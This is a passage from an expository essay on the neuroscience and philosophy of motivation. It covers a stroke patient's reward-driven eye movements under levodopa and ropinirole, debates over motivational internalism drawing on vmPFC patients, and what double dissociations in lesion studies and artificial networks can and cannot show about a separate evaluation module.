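Adam and colleagues tested him with two games that people play by moving their eyes. In the first, a light turned from red to amber to green, and the player had to look at a target as soon as it turned green. The amber light lasted about three-quarters of a second, but its exact length varied. The faster the player's eyes moved, the more he won:

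*reward in pence = 150 × e^(−t/100)*

where *t* is the time since the green light, in milliseconds. Players who waited for the green light typically took about 280 milliseconds and won about 9p. To win much more, they had to guess when it would appear and prepare the movement in advance. A guess that landed 63 milliseconds after the green light won about 80p, while one that came too early cost a 10p fine. Even if half the guesses were too early, guessing would bring in an average of (80 − 10) ÷ 2, or 35p.

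Healthy men of about KD's age worked this out. On average, 42 per cent of their eye movements were guesses, and half of these guesses succeeded. They also guessed more often as the session went on. KD guessed only 8 per cent of the time and did not guess more often over 500 trials.

In the second game, a target appeared on the left or right, and the player looked at it as fast as possible. Only one side was rewarded, and the rewarded side switched every 10 to 14 trials. Healthy men were 13 milliseconds faster towards the rewarded side, but KD was equally fast towards both.

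An hour after his first dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, KD played differently. He stayed on levodopa for months, stopped for four weeks, and then began ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. The results followed the drugs:

| | Reaction time to the side that paid | Reaction time to the other side | Guesses in the traffic-light game | Winnings per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
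| Healthy men | 206 ms | 219 ms | 42% | 18p |
| KD before treatment | 235 ms | 236 ms | 8% | 14p |
| One hour after 100 mg of levodopa | 211 ms | 238 ms | 14% at first, 43% by the end | More than before |
| After months of levodopa, 100 mg three times a day | 206 ms | 242 ms | 33% | 23p |
| After four weeks without drugs | No significant difference | No significant difference | Close to the level before treatment | 14p |
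| On ropinirole, up to 4 mg a day | 183 ms | 208 ms | 45% | 27p |

His apathy also improved moderately on levodopa. On ropinirole he talked more spontaneously, took more interest in what was happening around him and found a job. His score for lost initiative fell to 4, within the normal range.

This single case is persuasive because the researchers gave KD one treatment, withdrew it and then gave him another. If he had just been recovering from his strokes, he should have kept improving during the four weeks without drugs. Practice made him faster overall, but it doesn't explain why levodopa sped up his eye movements on one side only. Six healthy men who repeated the games an hour later without a drug showed no further change. Other healthy volunteers took levodopa and a placebo on different days without knowing which was which, and levodopa made no significant difference to their speed or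 winnings.

KD was not blinded in this way, so hope may have contributed to his recovery. Hope could more easily have affected his conversation and job search than it could have affected a difference of 27 milliseconds between two sides of a screen. We also can't tell from one patient how many others would respond. KD still had part of the damaged structure on both sides of his brain, and someone who had lost all of it might not benefit.

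KD ignored the reward in the second game too, even though it had no fines. This counts against the possibility, which Adam and colleagues consider, that he was only avoiding risk in the first game. Risk avoidance would also have explained why he guessed more when taking ropinirole, since drugs of this kind can increase risk-taking in some people with Parkinson's disease.

It is less clear which step the drugs repaired. Adam and colleagues describe KD as insensitive to reward, and the damage to his pallidum was mainly in the part connected with the orbitofrontal cortex and vmPFC, so he may not have valued the money. Or he may have valued it normally without being energised by it, like Schmidt's patients. His eye movements can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they show only how the reward affected his behaviour. Recording his skin conductance before and after treatment would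 have helped.

A dopamine drug restored the effect of reward in KD, which is also puzzling because a scan showed that the dopamine supply to his caudate and putamen was intact. Schmidt's Parkinson's patients, who lacked dopamine, still squeezed harder for more money, so a shortage of dopamine doesn't always remove the effect of reward. Perhaps the drug made up for a weakened connection in KD by strengthening the signal going into it. Adam and colleagues suggest that the drug may have acted on the undamaged striatum, on surviving parts of the pallidum or on the prefrontal cortex.

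### The reward and the effort

KD might also have found the reward attractive enough but the effort too great. Researchers study this with *effort-based choice*, in which a person or animal decides whether a reward is worth working for. In a typical experiment, an animal can work hard for a preferred food or take a less attractive one for little or no work. Adam and colleagues cite research in which rats switched to feeding that took less effort after experimenters disrupted dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

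In a simple model,

*value of acting = b × reward − k × effort²*

where *b* is the weight a person gives to the reward and *k* the weight given to the effort, and the person acts if the result exceeds some threshold. Squaring the effort reflects the fact that each extra bit of it feels harder than the last.

In the example of the woman who knows which flat she wants but doesn't call about it, the flat might be worth 10, the effort of calling 2 and the threshold 1. If *b* and *k* are both 1, calling has a value of 10 − 4 = 6, so she calls. If *b* falls to 0.3, the value is 3 − 4 = −1 and she doesn't call. If *b* stays at 1 but *k* rises to 3, the value is 10 − 12 = −2 and she doesn't call either, so her flatmate would see the same behaviour in both cases.

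Offering her many combinations of reward and effort could distinguish a low *b* from a high *k*. If *b* were low, she would turn down small rewards even when they took almost no effort. If *k* were high, she would accept easy offers even for small rewards, but refuse demanding ones unless the reward was very large.

In a 2018 study, Le Heron and others offered Parkinson's patients various sums of money for squeezing a handle, once on their usual dopamine medication and once off it. Apathetic patients refused more offers than the others, especially when the reward was small, which suggests that they gave too little weight to reward. The medication mainly made patients more willing to work hard for large rewards, whether or not they were apathetic. Dopamine and apathy therefore affected different choices, so a shortage of dopamine can't fully explain apathy in Parkinson's disease.

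The medication result alone doesn't show which weight dopamine changes. A patient might accept a hard squeeze for a large sum because the sum seems more attractive or the squeeze less of a burden. In KD's second game, looking left took no more effort than looking right, but levodopa made him faster only on the side that paid, so at least part of its effect depended on the reward.

Dopamine does affect apathy in some patients with Parkinson's disease. Surgeons can treat the movement symptoms by implanting electrodes that stimulate a structure deep in the brain, and doctors often reduce the patient's dopamine medication afterwards. Adam and colleagues describe research in which some patients then became apathetic and recovered when they took the dopamine drug ropinirole. In another study, patients who became apathetic after this operation had lost more of the dopamine supply to regions involved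 in emotion and reward, including the orbitofrontal cortex, than patients who didn't.

Le Heron and colleagues distinguish two possible functions of dopamine. Brief bursts and dips signal prediction errors, from which a person learns. Slower changes in its level seem to control how vigorously the person acts. KD's guesses increased gradually during his first session on levodopa, as if he was learning, but he stopped guessing when he came off the drug. If levodopa had only helped him learn a strategy, he should have remembered it for at least some of those four weeks. Adam and colleagues therefore suspect that it also increased his vigour or made effort less of a deterrent.

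In the framework of Le Heron and colleagues, a valuation system, which includes the vmPFC, works out what an outcome is worth. A mediating system, which includes the ventral striatum, the anterior cingulate cortex and dopamine, uses that value to activate a motor system. The mediating system roughly corresponds to the activation step in the four-step scheme. But in the same review, Le Heron and colleagues also place the ventral striatum in the valuation system and doubt that the three systems are separate. A lesion of the ventral striatum could therefore reduce both the value of a reward and its power to produce action.

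### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *liking* a reward, which is the pleasure of having it, from *wanting* it. Wanting, as he uses the word, is the pull of the reward, or of something that signals it, which makes an animal approach the reward and work for it. Researchers judge whether a rat likes sugar from its face, since rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape at something bitter, and they judge whether it wants sugar from what it will do to get it. By these measures, the rats without dopamine described earlier still liked sugar but no longer wanted it.

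Berridge's wanting is also different from thinking that something would be good to have, because a person can think that without feeling any pull towards it. The professor thought he ought to get up and eat, and he did so without appetite or enthusiasm.

Le Heron and colleagues published an interview with a woman who had become apathetic after disease of the brain's small blood vessels. She used to sew all her daughter's clothes, but now she mostly watched television. She said nothing was stopping her from reading except that she couldn't be bothered. Yet she laughed about annoying her husband, and she very much enjoyed the cinema when her daughter took her. When the doctor asked whether she would like to sew again, part of her wanted to say yes. She seems to have lost most of her desire to do things, even though she could still enjoy many of them.

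The opposite imbalance may occur too. Some people who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease start to gamble or binge on food. One explanation is that the drugs make them want these things more but not enjoy them more.

Not every patient with basal ganglia damage keeps liking things as this woman did. Habib's retired policeman had been particular about food, but after his strokes he seemed as satisfied with dishes he used to dislike as with his favourites. He may no longer have preferred one taste to another, in which case his valuation had changed as well as his activation. According to Habib, Berridge considers the lower part of the pallidum necessary for a normal reaction of pleasure to a sweet taste, so damage there could reduce liking directly.

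Schmidt's experiment doesn't settle this, because a person's skin can respond to money they would enjoy, money they feel drawn to, or merely a large number. A more complete test would have people with auto-activation deficit taste and rate several foods, choose between them, and then squeeze a handle to get more. Patients who rated and chose as they had before their illness, but squeezed equally hard for every food, would still value the foods as before, but those values would no longer move them to act. If patients also rated all the foods alike, at least part of their inactivity would come from a problem with valuation.

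## Whether a person who is not moved still holds the judgment

When someone calls lying wrong and then lies without any reluctance, other people tend to doubt that he meant it. *Motivational internalism* generalizes this doubt into the claim that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right, or the best thing to do, is at least slightly motivated to do it, though a stronger motivation may win. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation*, a person lies about prior commitments to avoid doing what she thinks is right, but still has some motivation to do it. Strong internalists think that such a judgment necessarily comes with motivation. Externalists agree that it commonly does, but think a person could make the judgment without being motivated at all.

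Internalism is hard to combine with another popular view, the Humean theory of motivation, on which belief alone never moves anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a woman who believes that an antibiotic cures a certain infection. The belief won't get her to take it unless she also thinks she has the infection and, say, wants to be cured. If moral judgments are beliefs, it is hard to see how they could guarantee motivation. Some philosophers conclude that moral judgments express desires, and others that moral beliefs are an exception to the Humean theory. Externalists deny that moral judgments guarantee motivation, and people with vmPFC damage might show that they are right.

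### Roskies's argument

The philosopher Adina Roskies made this case in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003). Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Internalism is worth arguing about only if it makes a substantive claim, namely that anyone who believes it is right to do something in certain circumstances is motivated to do it in those circumstances.
2. People who suffer vmPFC damage as adults still have moral beliefs.
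3. These beliefs don't motivate them, as their conduct and their missing skin responses to disturbing pictures show.
4. Substantive internalism is therefore false.

The opening premise keeps internalists from simply replying that moral judgments motivate everyone who is rational, and that the patients are not rational. If being rational just means being moved by one's judgments, no patient could refute that claim, and we would learn nothing from it about how judgment works.

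There is good evidence that the patients have moral beliefs. EVR scored near the top of a scale of moral reasoning and gave firm answers to simpler questions. Fileva and Tresan quote some of these answers in *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* (2019). Asked about a man who stole milk, bread and cheese because he had no money to feed his three starving children, EVR said the man was wrong. He called it "a matter of principle" and added that the man could have asked or begged for food.

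The evidence that such beliefs don't motivate the patients is less direct. EVR condemned theft, but few of the Iowa group's patients injured as adults stole anything, and their bad decisions mostly hurt themselves. Jasser (2017) similarly notes in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* that EVR needed two hours to get ready for work and spent some whole days shaving and washing his hair, which is imprudent but hardly immoral. Jasser therefore thinks internalism should be about what a person judges she ought to do, all things considered, whether the reasons are moral or not. She adds that she has seen no reports of patients using the word "ought".

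On Jasser's version, the three card players who named the bad decks provide a better test than EVR's opinions about theft, because the players judged and chose in the same situation. But although they said which decks were bad, nobody seems to have asked them which deck they ought to take next.

### Repeating a rule or only supposing it

An atheist can say that eating meat on Good Friday is "wrong" and mean only that Catholics think so. Philosophers call this using a moral word in an "inverted commas" sense. If the patients speak this way, they describe other people's morality without making moral judgments of their own, so they are not counterexamples to internalism. Roskies attributes this reply to Kennett and Fine (*Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*), among others.

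EVR's answer about the stolen food doesn't sound like a report of public opinion, since many people would excuse a father with starving children. But a man who had learned many rules could also give the same answer by applying one of them.

Michael Cholbi (2006) accepted that the patients understand moral words and don't use them in the inverted commas sense, but he denied that their answers show belief. A person can work out that if enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong, without believing either claim. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that this can't explain how patients answer a plain question like "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" To get from the conditional to a "yes", they must also believe that enslaving people is wrong.

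Cholbi also argued that people show their beliefs in feelings and conduct as well as words, so the patients' indifference counts against their having moral beliefs. Roskies replies that if believers must always feel and act accordingly, Cholbi has assumed the internalism he wants to defend, and if they only usually do, the patients may be exceptions. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle how far to trust what the patients say. People trust one another's moral statements partly because conduct tends to match them, and these patients' conduct matches their statements less often.

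Cholbi's last objection is that the patients read other people's minds poorly and so may misreport their own. Roskies replies that their difficulty is with feelings. They do badly at spotting social blunders, which requires working out who would be hurt, but they pass standard tests of understanding that someone can hold a false belief. She also notes that some of the evidence for their lack of emotion comes from their own reports, so a critic can't easily accept those reports while dismissing what they say about their beliefs. Patients with this damage often do have poor insight, but someone who fails to notice that he has become reckless may still know that he disapproves of theft.

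Roskies proposes that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts, but not to keep or use them. On her account, damage in adulthood stops moral beliefs from activating emotion and motivation as they normally would. She compares the patients to people with hippocampal damage, who form few new memories but keep many old ones and still believe what they remember. Her proposal also fits the two young adults injured in infancy, who reasoned about morality like children.

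### When the judgments themselves change

Roskies's 2003 paper describes the patients' moral beliefs as normal, but Koenigs, Young and colleagues reported in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007) that some of those beliefs are not. They compared six people who had vmPFC damage on both sides with 12 healthy people and 12 people whose brain damage spared regions important for emotion. All six had weak skin responses to emotional pictures and reduced empathy and guilt.

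Everyone read 50 short scenarios and answered "yes" or "no" to a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?" Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas, in which the harm is more direct, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. A separate group of healthy people had rated the actions in the dilemmas for emotion on a seven-point scale, giving the personal ones 5.9 and the impersonal ones 3.0.

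The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral scenarios or the impersonal dilemmas. On the personal dilemmas, the vmPFC patients' odds of saying "yes" were 2.8 times those of healthy people and 3.3 times those of the other patients. The difference came entirely from 13 dilemmas that divided the comparison groups, such as whether to smother one's baby to save several people. On each of these, a larger share of the vmPFC patients said "yes". On the other eight, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, all the vmPFC patients said "no".

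Koenigs and colleagues call the patients' answers "utilitarian", because they favour the greatest total welfare even at the cost of harming someone. Kahane and Shackel objected in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?* (2008) that many of the scenarios don't set welfare against duty at all. Five moral philosophers had sorted them, and found such a conflict in fewer than half the moral scenarios. Koenigs and colleagues then reanalysed their data using the philosophers' classification. These are the percentages of answers in favour of the utilitarian option or the selfish act:

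| What the scenario sets against duty | vmPFC patients | Healthy people | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The welfare of more people (15 scenarios) | 71% | 51% | 49% |
| Self-interest (9 scenarios) | 6% | 2% | 10% |

The reanalysis answers the objection about classification. It also shows that the patients rejected nearly all the selfish acts, which makes it hard to see them as simply callous. There were only six patients, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites several later studies that found the same pattern, including some in people with frontal head injuries or frontotemporal dementia.

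The patients' judgments also differ outside dilemmas. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that the patients judge acts mostly by outcome and give too little weight to intention, for example when somebody tries to harm another person and fails.

So the patients' moral judgment is not wholly intact. Roskies's argument can survive this, because it requires only that the patients make real moral judgments, even if those judgments are abnormal. Many philosophers are utilitarians, and nobody denies that they have moral beliefs. The unusual answers also count against the inverted commas reply, since a patient who only reported what others think should have given the popular answer.

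But internalists can also draw on the study. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that patients who feel no aversion to a harm fall back on explicit rules, such as "don't hurt people" and "save as many as you can". If that is right, feeling normally helps to produce some moral judgments, and the patients reach theirs in a different way. An internalist could say that a conclusion reached by rule alone is only a substitute for a moral judgment, but she would need a reason other than its failure to motivate.

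The question "Would you?" is also ambiguous, since it may ask for a moral opinion or for a prediction about oneself. If a patient's "no" means that he wouldn't abandon the baby, he is reporting a motive as well as a judgment, whereas Roskies needs a judgment without a motive. The answers had no consequences either. *The role of social cognition in decision making* contrasts them with a bargaining game in which the patients won or lost money, and points out that nobody knows what the patients would do in a real dilemma.

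### Deciding what to do oneself

Philip Gerrans and Jeanette Kennett think the patients can judge in the abstract but have trouble judging what they themselves should do. In *Neurosentimentalism and moral agency* (2010), they argue that moral judgment requires "mental time travel", the ability to imagine oneself in the past and in possible futures. If the patients can't do this properly, we can't tell from EVR's opinion of a thief in a story whether he could judge his own choices.

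Besides EVR, they cite an amnesic woman whose psychologist had her sit in her supervisor's chair and assess her own case. There she sensibly recommended applying for a disability pension and not driving again, but back in her own chair she insisted that she would return to work and be as capable as before within a year or two.

Fileva and Tresan are unconvinced by either case. They think the woman's optimism looks like ordinary wishful thinking. The evidence about EVR is that he couldn't choose a restaurant and that, after listing his options, he said he still wouldn't know what to do. Choosing a restaurant isn't a moral question, and he didn't obviously find it easier to decide for other people. When asked whether a fictional husband should steal a drug for his dying wife, he was reluctant to choose, and the examiner had to press him.

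Fileva and Tresan also argue that even if people who can't imagine their futures do judge badly, this might be a fact about human psychology and not about what moral judgment is. In *Autonoesis and Moral Agency* (2019), Gerrans and Kennett reply that they would be happy to have made a claim about real human beings. In *Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency* (2017), they say that people who can't "feel the future" are impaired as agents, perhaps only to a degree. That claim is more plausible than saying the patients can't judge at all, but it concedes more to Roskies.

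Like vmPFC patients, patients with hippocampal damage struggle to imagine detailed futures. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues gave them similar dilemmas in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016). They approved of the utilitarian options less often than healthy people did and showed more emotional arousal. Difficulty imagining the future therefore doesn't prevent people from answering moral questions, and by itself it can't explain the vmPFC patients' utilitarian answers.

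A simpler version of the reply doesn't depend on mental time travel. Internalism says that people who judge an option best are motivated to take it. EVR never judged any restaurant best, so his failure to choose one can't refute internalism. This seems right about EVR's indecision, but it doesn't cover people who say which option is worse and take it anyway.

### Too little motivation or none

Roskies needs patients who have no motivation at all to do what they judge right, because internalists accept that other motives can outweigh that motivation. Bad behaviour can't show that a patient has none, since a man who breaks a promise may still have felt some motivation to keep it.

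This is why the skin conductance results matter to her argument. But the responses were measured mainly while patients looked at pictures, not when they had to act on a moral judgment. In *Normative Judgement, Normative Motivation and the Case of VM Patient*, Yang doubts that skin conductance measures motivation at all. Results from people with auto-activation deficit support this doubt, since their skin responded to money that didn't make them squeeze harder. These results don't prove that effort can occur without arousal, but they do show that measuring arousal is a poor substitute for measuring effort.

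Some of the patients' motives are also too strong. Koenigs and colleagues mention that vmPFC patients rejected unfair offers of money unusually often, and attribute this to poorly controlled anger. Someone who gives up money because an offer is unfair is moved by unfairness, at least when he is its victim.

In *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017), Leary offers internalists another defense, arguing that the patients make weaker judgments about what they ought to do and are correspondingly less motivated. This fits the 2024 experiment in which vmPFC patients squeezed a handle to benefit another person, but less hard than other people did. However, nobody asked them how strongly they thought they ought to help. If patients who felt as obliged as anyone else still squeezed less hard, that would count against Leary's explanation, though strong internalism could still be true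 as long as they squeezed at all.

The evidence so far doesn't refute strong internalism, but it does make it unlikely that a firm moral judgment always brings a *normal* amount of motivation. People with abulia are a second and perhaps harder test case for internalists, because some of them do almost nothing for any reason.

### Wanting as a kind of learning

On the Humean theory, patients who believe an act is right but aren't moved to do it lack a desire. To check this, one needs to know what a desire is apart from its effects on behaviour. In 2004 the philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed that a person's desire for something consists in her brain treating it as a reward. When she perceives or thinks that it has come about, this tends to produce a signal from which she learns to repeat whatever led to it. Schroeder identifies this signal with the release of dopamine. People who want something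 also usually try to get it and feel pleased when they do, but he considers these effects of the desire and not the desire itself.

A person can want something without being disposed to do anything about it. Someone who wants it to have been sunny at her sister's wedding yesterday can't act on that desire, but learning that it was sunny would still be a reward for her.

By this standard, vmPFC patients have desires, since they can learn from reliable rewards. But in the experiment with Japanese characters, they learned poorly from being wrong. Schroeder treats aversions as the counterpart of desires, tied to punishment instead of reward, so the patients may have kept more of their desires than of their aversions. That would matter for morality, because much of it consists of prohibitions.

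The theory also separates two conditions that Roskies's argument treats alike. In the first, a patient believes that he should help a stranger, but the stranger's relief is no longer a reward for him, so he has the belief without the desire, as the Humean theory allows. In the second, the stranger's relief is still a reward and he still wants to help, but the desire does not influence what he does. An observer would see him fail to help in both cases.

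An experimenter could test learning and motivation separately by letting patients learn by trial and error which of two buttons earns money for another person, then seeing whether they will squeeze a handle for that person's benefit. Patients who learned as well as they did when earning money for themselves, but wouldn't squeeze the handle, would still want to help in Schroeder's sense. Many people would find that odd, since wanting to help usually means being inclined to do it. Anyone who thinks a desire must tend to produce action will reject Schroeder's definition and say that these patients don't want to help.

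## What a separate evaluation module would be, and what lesions can show

The three card players who named the losing decks and kept choosing them seem to have predicted the consequences correctly but evaluated them badly. Their choices alone don't show that evaluation is a module, a part of the mind that damage can remove without disturbing the world model. People who call evaluation "separate" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

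People who call evaluation a separate module may mean that a theorist can *specify* what someone cares about without mentioning what he expects. A country's tax rates and a company's accounts are separate in this way, though an accountant needs both to work out the bill. They may also mean that the brain *stores* evaluation and prediction in different tissue, as an artificial network might store them in different connections. They may mean that people *learn* the two separately, so that someone can acquire or revise one without the other. Or they may mean that evaluation can *break down* while prediction stays intact.

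A single lesion can impair two distinct functions if both depend on the same tissue. This may happen in the OFC, where the same tissue might help to predict an outcome and to set its current value. Evaluation might also fail alone in an adult like EVR, who has already learned the facts, even if children need evaluation to learn them.

### Multiplying predictions by weights

It is easy to specify the two apart, because this requires only a theory and not a discovery about the brain. A common form in reinforcement learning is

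*value = (predicted outcome 1 × weight 1) + (predicted outcome 2 × weight 2) + …*

The world model supplies the predicted outcomes, and the weights set how much each outcome counts for or against the option.

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the *successor representation*. For each situation, the agent keeps a list of the situations likely to follow and the number of times it expects to visit each, with later visits counting for less. Two situations that look different have similar lists if they lead to the same situations. To get the value of a situation, the agent multiplies the expected number of visits to each situation on its list by the reward available there and adds the results.

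A rat that works this way runs from a start box through a corridor to some food. If each step reduces the count by a tenth, the list for the start box is 1 for the start box itself, 0.9 for the corridor and 0.81 for the food box. When the food is worth 10 to the rat, the start box is worth 8.1. Once the rat has eaten its fill, the food is worth nothing, and the value of the start box drops to zero without another run through the maze. Healthy animals make this kind of adjustment in the devaluation experiments, but vmPFC patients failed to make it.

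The rat adjusts more slowly to a change in the maze. Suppose it is hungry again, and the experimenters put it in the corridor, which now leads to an empty box. The rat corrects its list for the corridor, but its list for the start box still includes 0.81 visits to the food. That list stays wrong until the rat has run from the start again, perhaps several times.

The lists also depend on the rat's habits, because they record where it will go if it behaves as usual, and its usual behaviour depends on what it values. A rat that never cared for what was in the left arm of a maze will have learned little about what follows from going there. So an agent can store predictions and rewards in different places and still not learn them independently.

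### The same bad choice from two different faults

Suppose a man has to choose between two business offers, A and B. He expects A to pay 1.0 now and lose him 0.8 later, and B to pay 0.8 now and lose him 0.1 later. He weights the pay at +10 and the loss at −10. He acts on his preferred option only if its value, multiplied by a "gain" that is normally 1, exceeds 3. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

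| What changes | Value of A | Value of B | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 8 = 2 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Takes B |
| Both weights fall to 0 | 0 | 0 | Has no reason to prefer either |
| Only the weight on losses falls to 0 | 10 | 8 | Takes A |
| The gain falls to 0.3 | 2, or 0.6 after the gain | 7, or 2.1 after the gain | Prefers B but doesn't act |
| He predicts a loss of only 0.1 from A | 10 − 1 = 9 | 7 | Takes A |

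The man with the low gain resembles the one who stood at his lawn mower. If a prompt lowers the threshold from 3 to 1, B passes it at 2.1 and A doesn't at 0.6, so he takes the better offer. A low gain also shrinks the difference between a large reward and a small one, much as the patients with auto-activation deficit squeezed no harder for larger sums. Prompting would do less for a man whose weights had both fallen to zero, because although he might act, he would have no reason to choose the better offer.

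The example also shows why "loss of value" is too vague a description of EVR. If both his weights had vanished, he would have dithered at the filing desk but would not have been particularly drawn to ruinous partnerships. If only the weight on losses had vanished, he would have entered the partnership promptly, because A beats B by 2. To explain both the dithering and the partnership, one has to suppose that he lost different weights for different kinds of outcome, or that his weights varied from day to day.

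Two of the men in the table take A. One expects the loss but gives it no weight, while the other cares about losses as much as anyone but doesn't expect this one. An adviser could tell them apart by telling both how large the loss will be. If both believe him, the man who didn't expect it will lower his estimate of A from 9 to 2 and switch to B, and the other will still take A.

Their choices alone would not reveal the difference, however many offers they considered. Value depends on the prediction multiplied by the weight, so a man who cares half as much about every loss makes the same choices as one who expects every loss to be half as large. Both men value A at 6 and B at 7.5. An examiner needs a separate measure of what the man expects, and asking him may change his expectations.

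Both of these men still choose B. With the weight on pay at 10, the weight on losses must fall from 10 to below about 2.9 before a man would choose A. A patient could therefore lose more than two-thirds of his aversion to losses and still pass a test built around these two offers.

### Why a dissociation doesn't prove a module

A person with a damaged knee may walk normally but be unable to run. This does not show that running uses a different joint from walking. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, use this example to explain why one ability can fail before another when both depend on the same part.

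Naming the bad decks could be easier than avoiding them. A faint sense that deck B is bad may be enough to answer the experimenter correctly, but too weak to outweigh a likely $100 on every card. If so, the three patients had one weakened signal that was strong enough only for the easier task, rather than an intact forecast cut off from a broken evaluation.

Double dissociations usually rule out this explanation, but not always. Suppose two tasks depend on one system. Performance on the first drops sharply only when damage is severe, while performance on the second declines steadily as damage increases. A patient with mild damage might score 90 on the first task and 70 on the second, and a patient with severe damage 20 and 40. Each patient does better on a different task, although both have damage to the same system. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a remedy from the neuropsychologist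 Tim Shallice, who compares the patients with each other on each task. Here the patient with mild damage scores higher on both, so the pattern isn't evidence for separate systems. Milner's results are, because the temporal patients did better than the frontal patients on word fluency and worse on verbal recall.

Even a pattern that meets Shallice's condition can arise without modules. One of his examples is a pair of patients who are blind in different parts of the visual field. Each sees what the other misses, but it would be odd to say that each part of the field has its own module.

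### Farah's interactive brain

Martha Farah, who later tested vmPFC patients with Fellows, questioned a different assumption behind the inference. When neuropsychologists infer from a patient what a damaged part of the brain did, they generally assume the other parts still work as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the "locality" assumption and argues it is probably false in general. If the parts of the brain continually influence one another, damage to one will change what the others do.

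One of Farah's examples is people who can't say whose face they are looking at, although indirect tests show that they still recognise it in some way. She prefers to explain this by damage to a single interactive system rather than by the loss of a separate module for conscious recognition, which would be an obvious explanation. The damaged system may retain enough information for a sensitive indirect test but too little for the patient to name the face. This pattern closely resembles that of patients who can name a bad deck but don't avoid it, except that their behaviour is impaired rather than their spoken answers.

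Locality probably failed in at least one of the studies of decisions. Rats with OFC damage had trouble with reversal learning, but rats that had also lost part of the amygdala did not. If the amygdala had kept working as before after the OFC damage, losing part of it should not have helped.

One can reject locality without accepting the rest of Farah's view, in which each piece of knowledge is spread over many units. A reply published with her article, *local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), points out that many neuropsychologists had already done so. The brain could have separate parts for prediction and evaluation even if damage to one disturbs the other.

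### Plaut's network

Some people with brain damage read concrete words like "rope" better than abstract words like "role", and others show the reverse. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites patient PW, who read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones, and patient CAV, who read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. Someone reasoning in the traditional way would infer that each kind of word has its own module.

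In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut published a counterexample, *Double dissociation without modularity*. His network learned to turn the spellings of 40 words, some concrete and some abstract, into meanings, and the meanings into pronunciations. No part of it was reserved for either kind of word. But the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made more use of "clean-up" units, which correct a rough first version of a meaning. When Plaut removed connections that carried information from the spelling, the network lost mostly abstract words. When he removed connections to the clean-up units, it lost mostly concrete ones.

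Bullinaria thinks the dispute is largely about the word "module". The two groups of connections contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so damage to them has different effects, and one could call them modules. This seems right, but while a neuropsychologist could correctly infer from the double dissociation that the network has two parts with different functions, she would be wrong to infer that one part handles concrete words and the other abstract words. Similarly, ventromedial damage might impair choices more than descriptions because choosing relies more on something the vmPFC does, which need not be evaluation.

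However, Malharin and colleagues report that random damage to either group of connections in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. They looked for the same effect in a simpler network with only two sets of units, one for letters and one for features of meaning. To simulate 100 patients, they trained ten versions of the network on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of one set of connections in each copy.

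Damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually impaired performance on abstract words more than on concrete words. At every level of damage, though, some simulated patients did worse on concrete words. A researcher who saw one patient of each type would have found a double dissociation, even though both patients had damage to the same set of connections. Damage to the connections among the features of meaning impaired performance on concrete words more and did not produce the reverse pattern, so even this simple network had developed some division of labour.

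The exceptions may be mostly chance. Malharin and colleagues counted any difference between the two kinds of word, however small, and with 100 patients some will fall on the unusual side. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this argument about another network with a single mechanism, in which the double dissociations were just the tails of a bell curve. Bullinaria adds that small networks exaggerate such effects, because losing one unit can change an answer. When he and Nick Chater used larger networks, the double dissociations disappeared, and damage reliably harmed irregular items more than regular ones. To avoid the problem, a network may need tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires, and Plaut's hidden layers had ten units each.

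Brains are not small in this sense, so losing a few cells should not produce double dissociations in patients. But a researcher who picks the most striking patients will still select cases from the extremes of the distribution. EVR, who became famous because his intelligence contrasted so sharply with his life, may be one of them.

Size does not remove every problem. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a single network to form English past tenses, both regular ones like "liked" and exceptions. An undamaged network got everything right. A network that lost 80 per cent of its connections before training got 75 per cent of the regular verbs and 22 per cent of the exceptions right. Another kept all its connections, but the regular ending was often missing from its training, and it got 38 per cent of the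 regular verbs and 97 per cent of the exceptions right. These scores easily meet Shallice's condition, but they arose because the two networks had been able to learn different things. Results from the patients injured in infancy therefore need to be interpreted with caution.

Recovery can also create a dissociation. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged an artificial neural network that read single words and found that it performed only slightly differently on the kinds of word they compared. After they retrained it, this small difference became a strong dissociation. Most patients in the decision-making studies took their tests long after their injuries, so some of the dissociation between their abilities may have developed during recovery.

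The results of these simulations also depend on how researchers inflict the damage. They may remove units or connections, weaken connections, or add noise. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) point out in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* that researchers have often assumed these methods are equivalent. That assumption matters just as much when someone switches off units in a language model.

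### Inference to the best explanation

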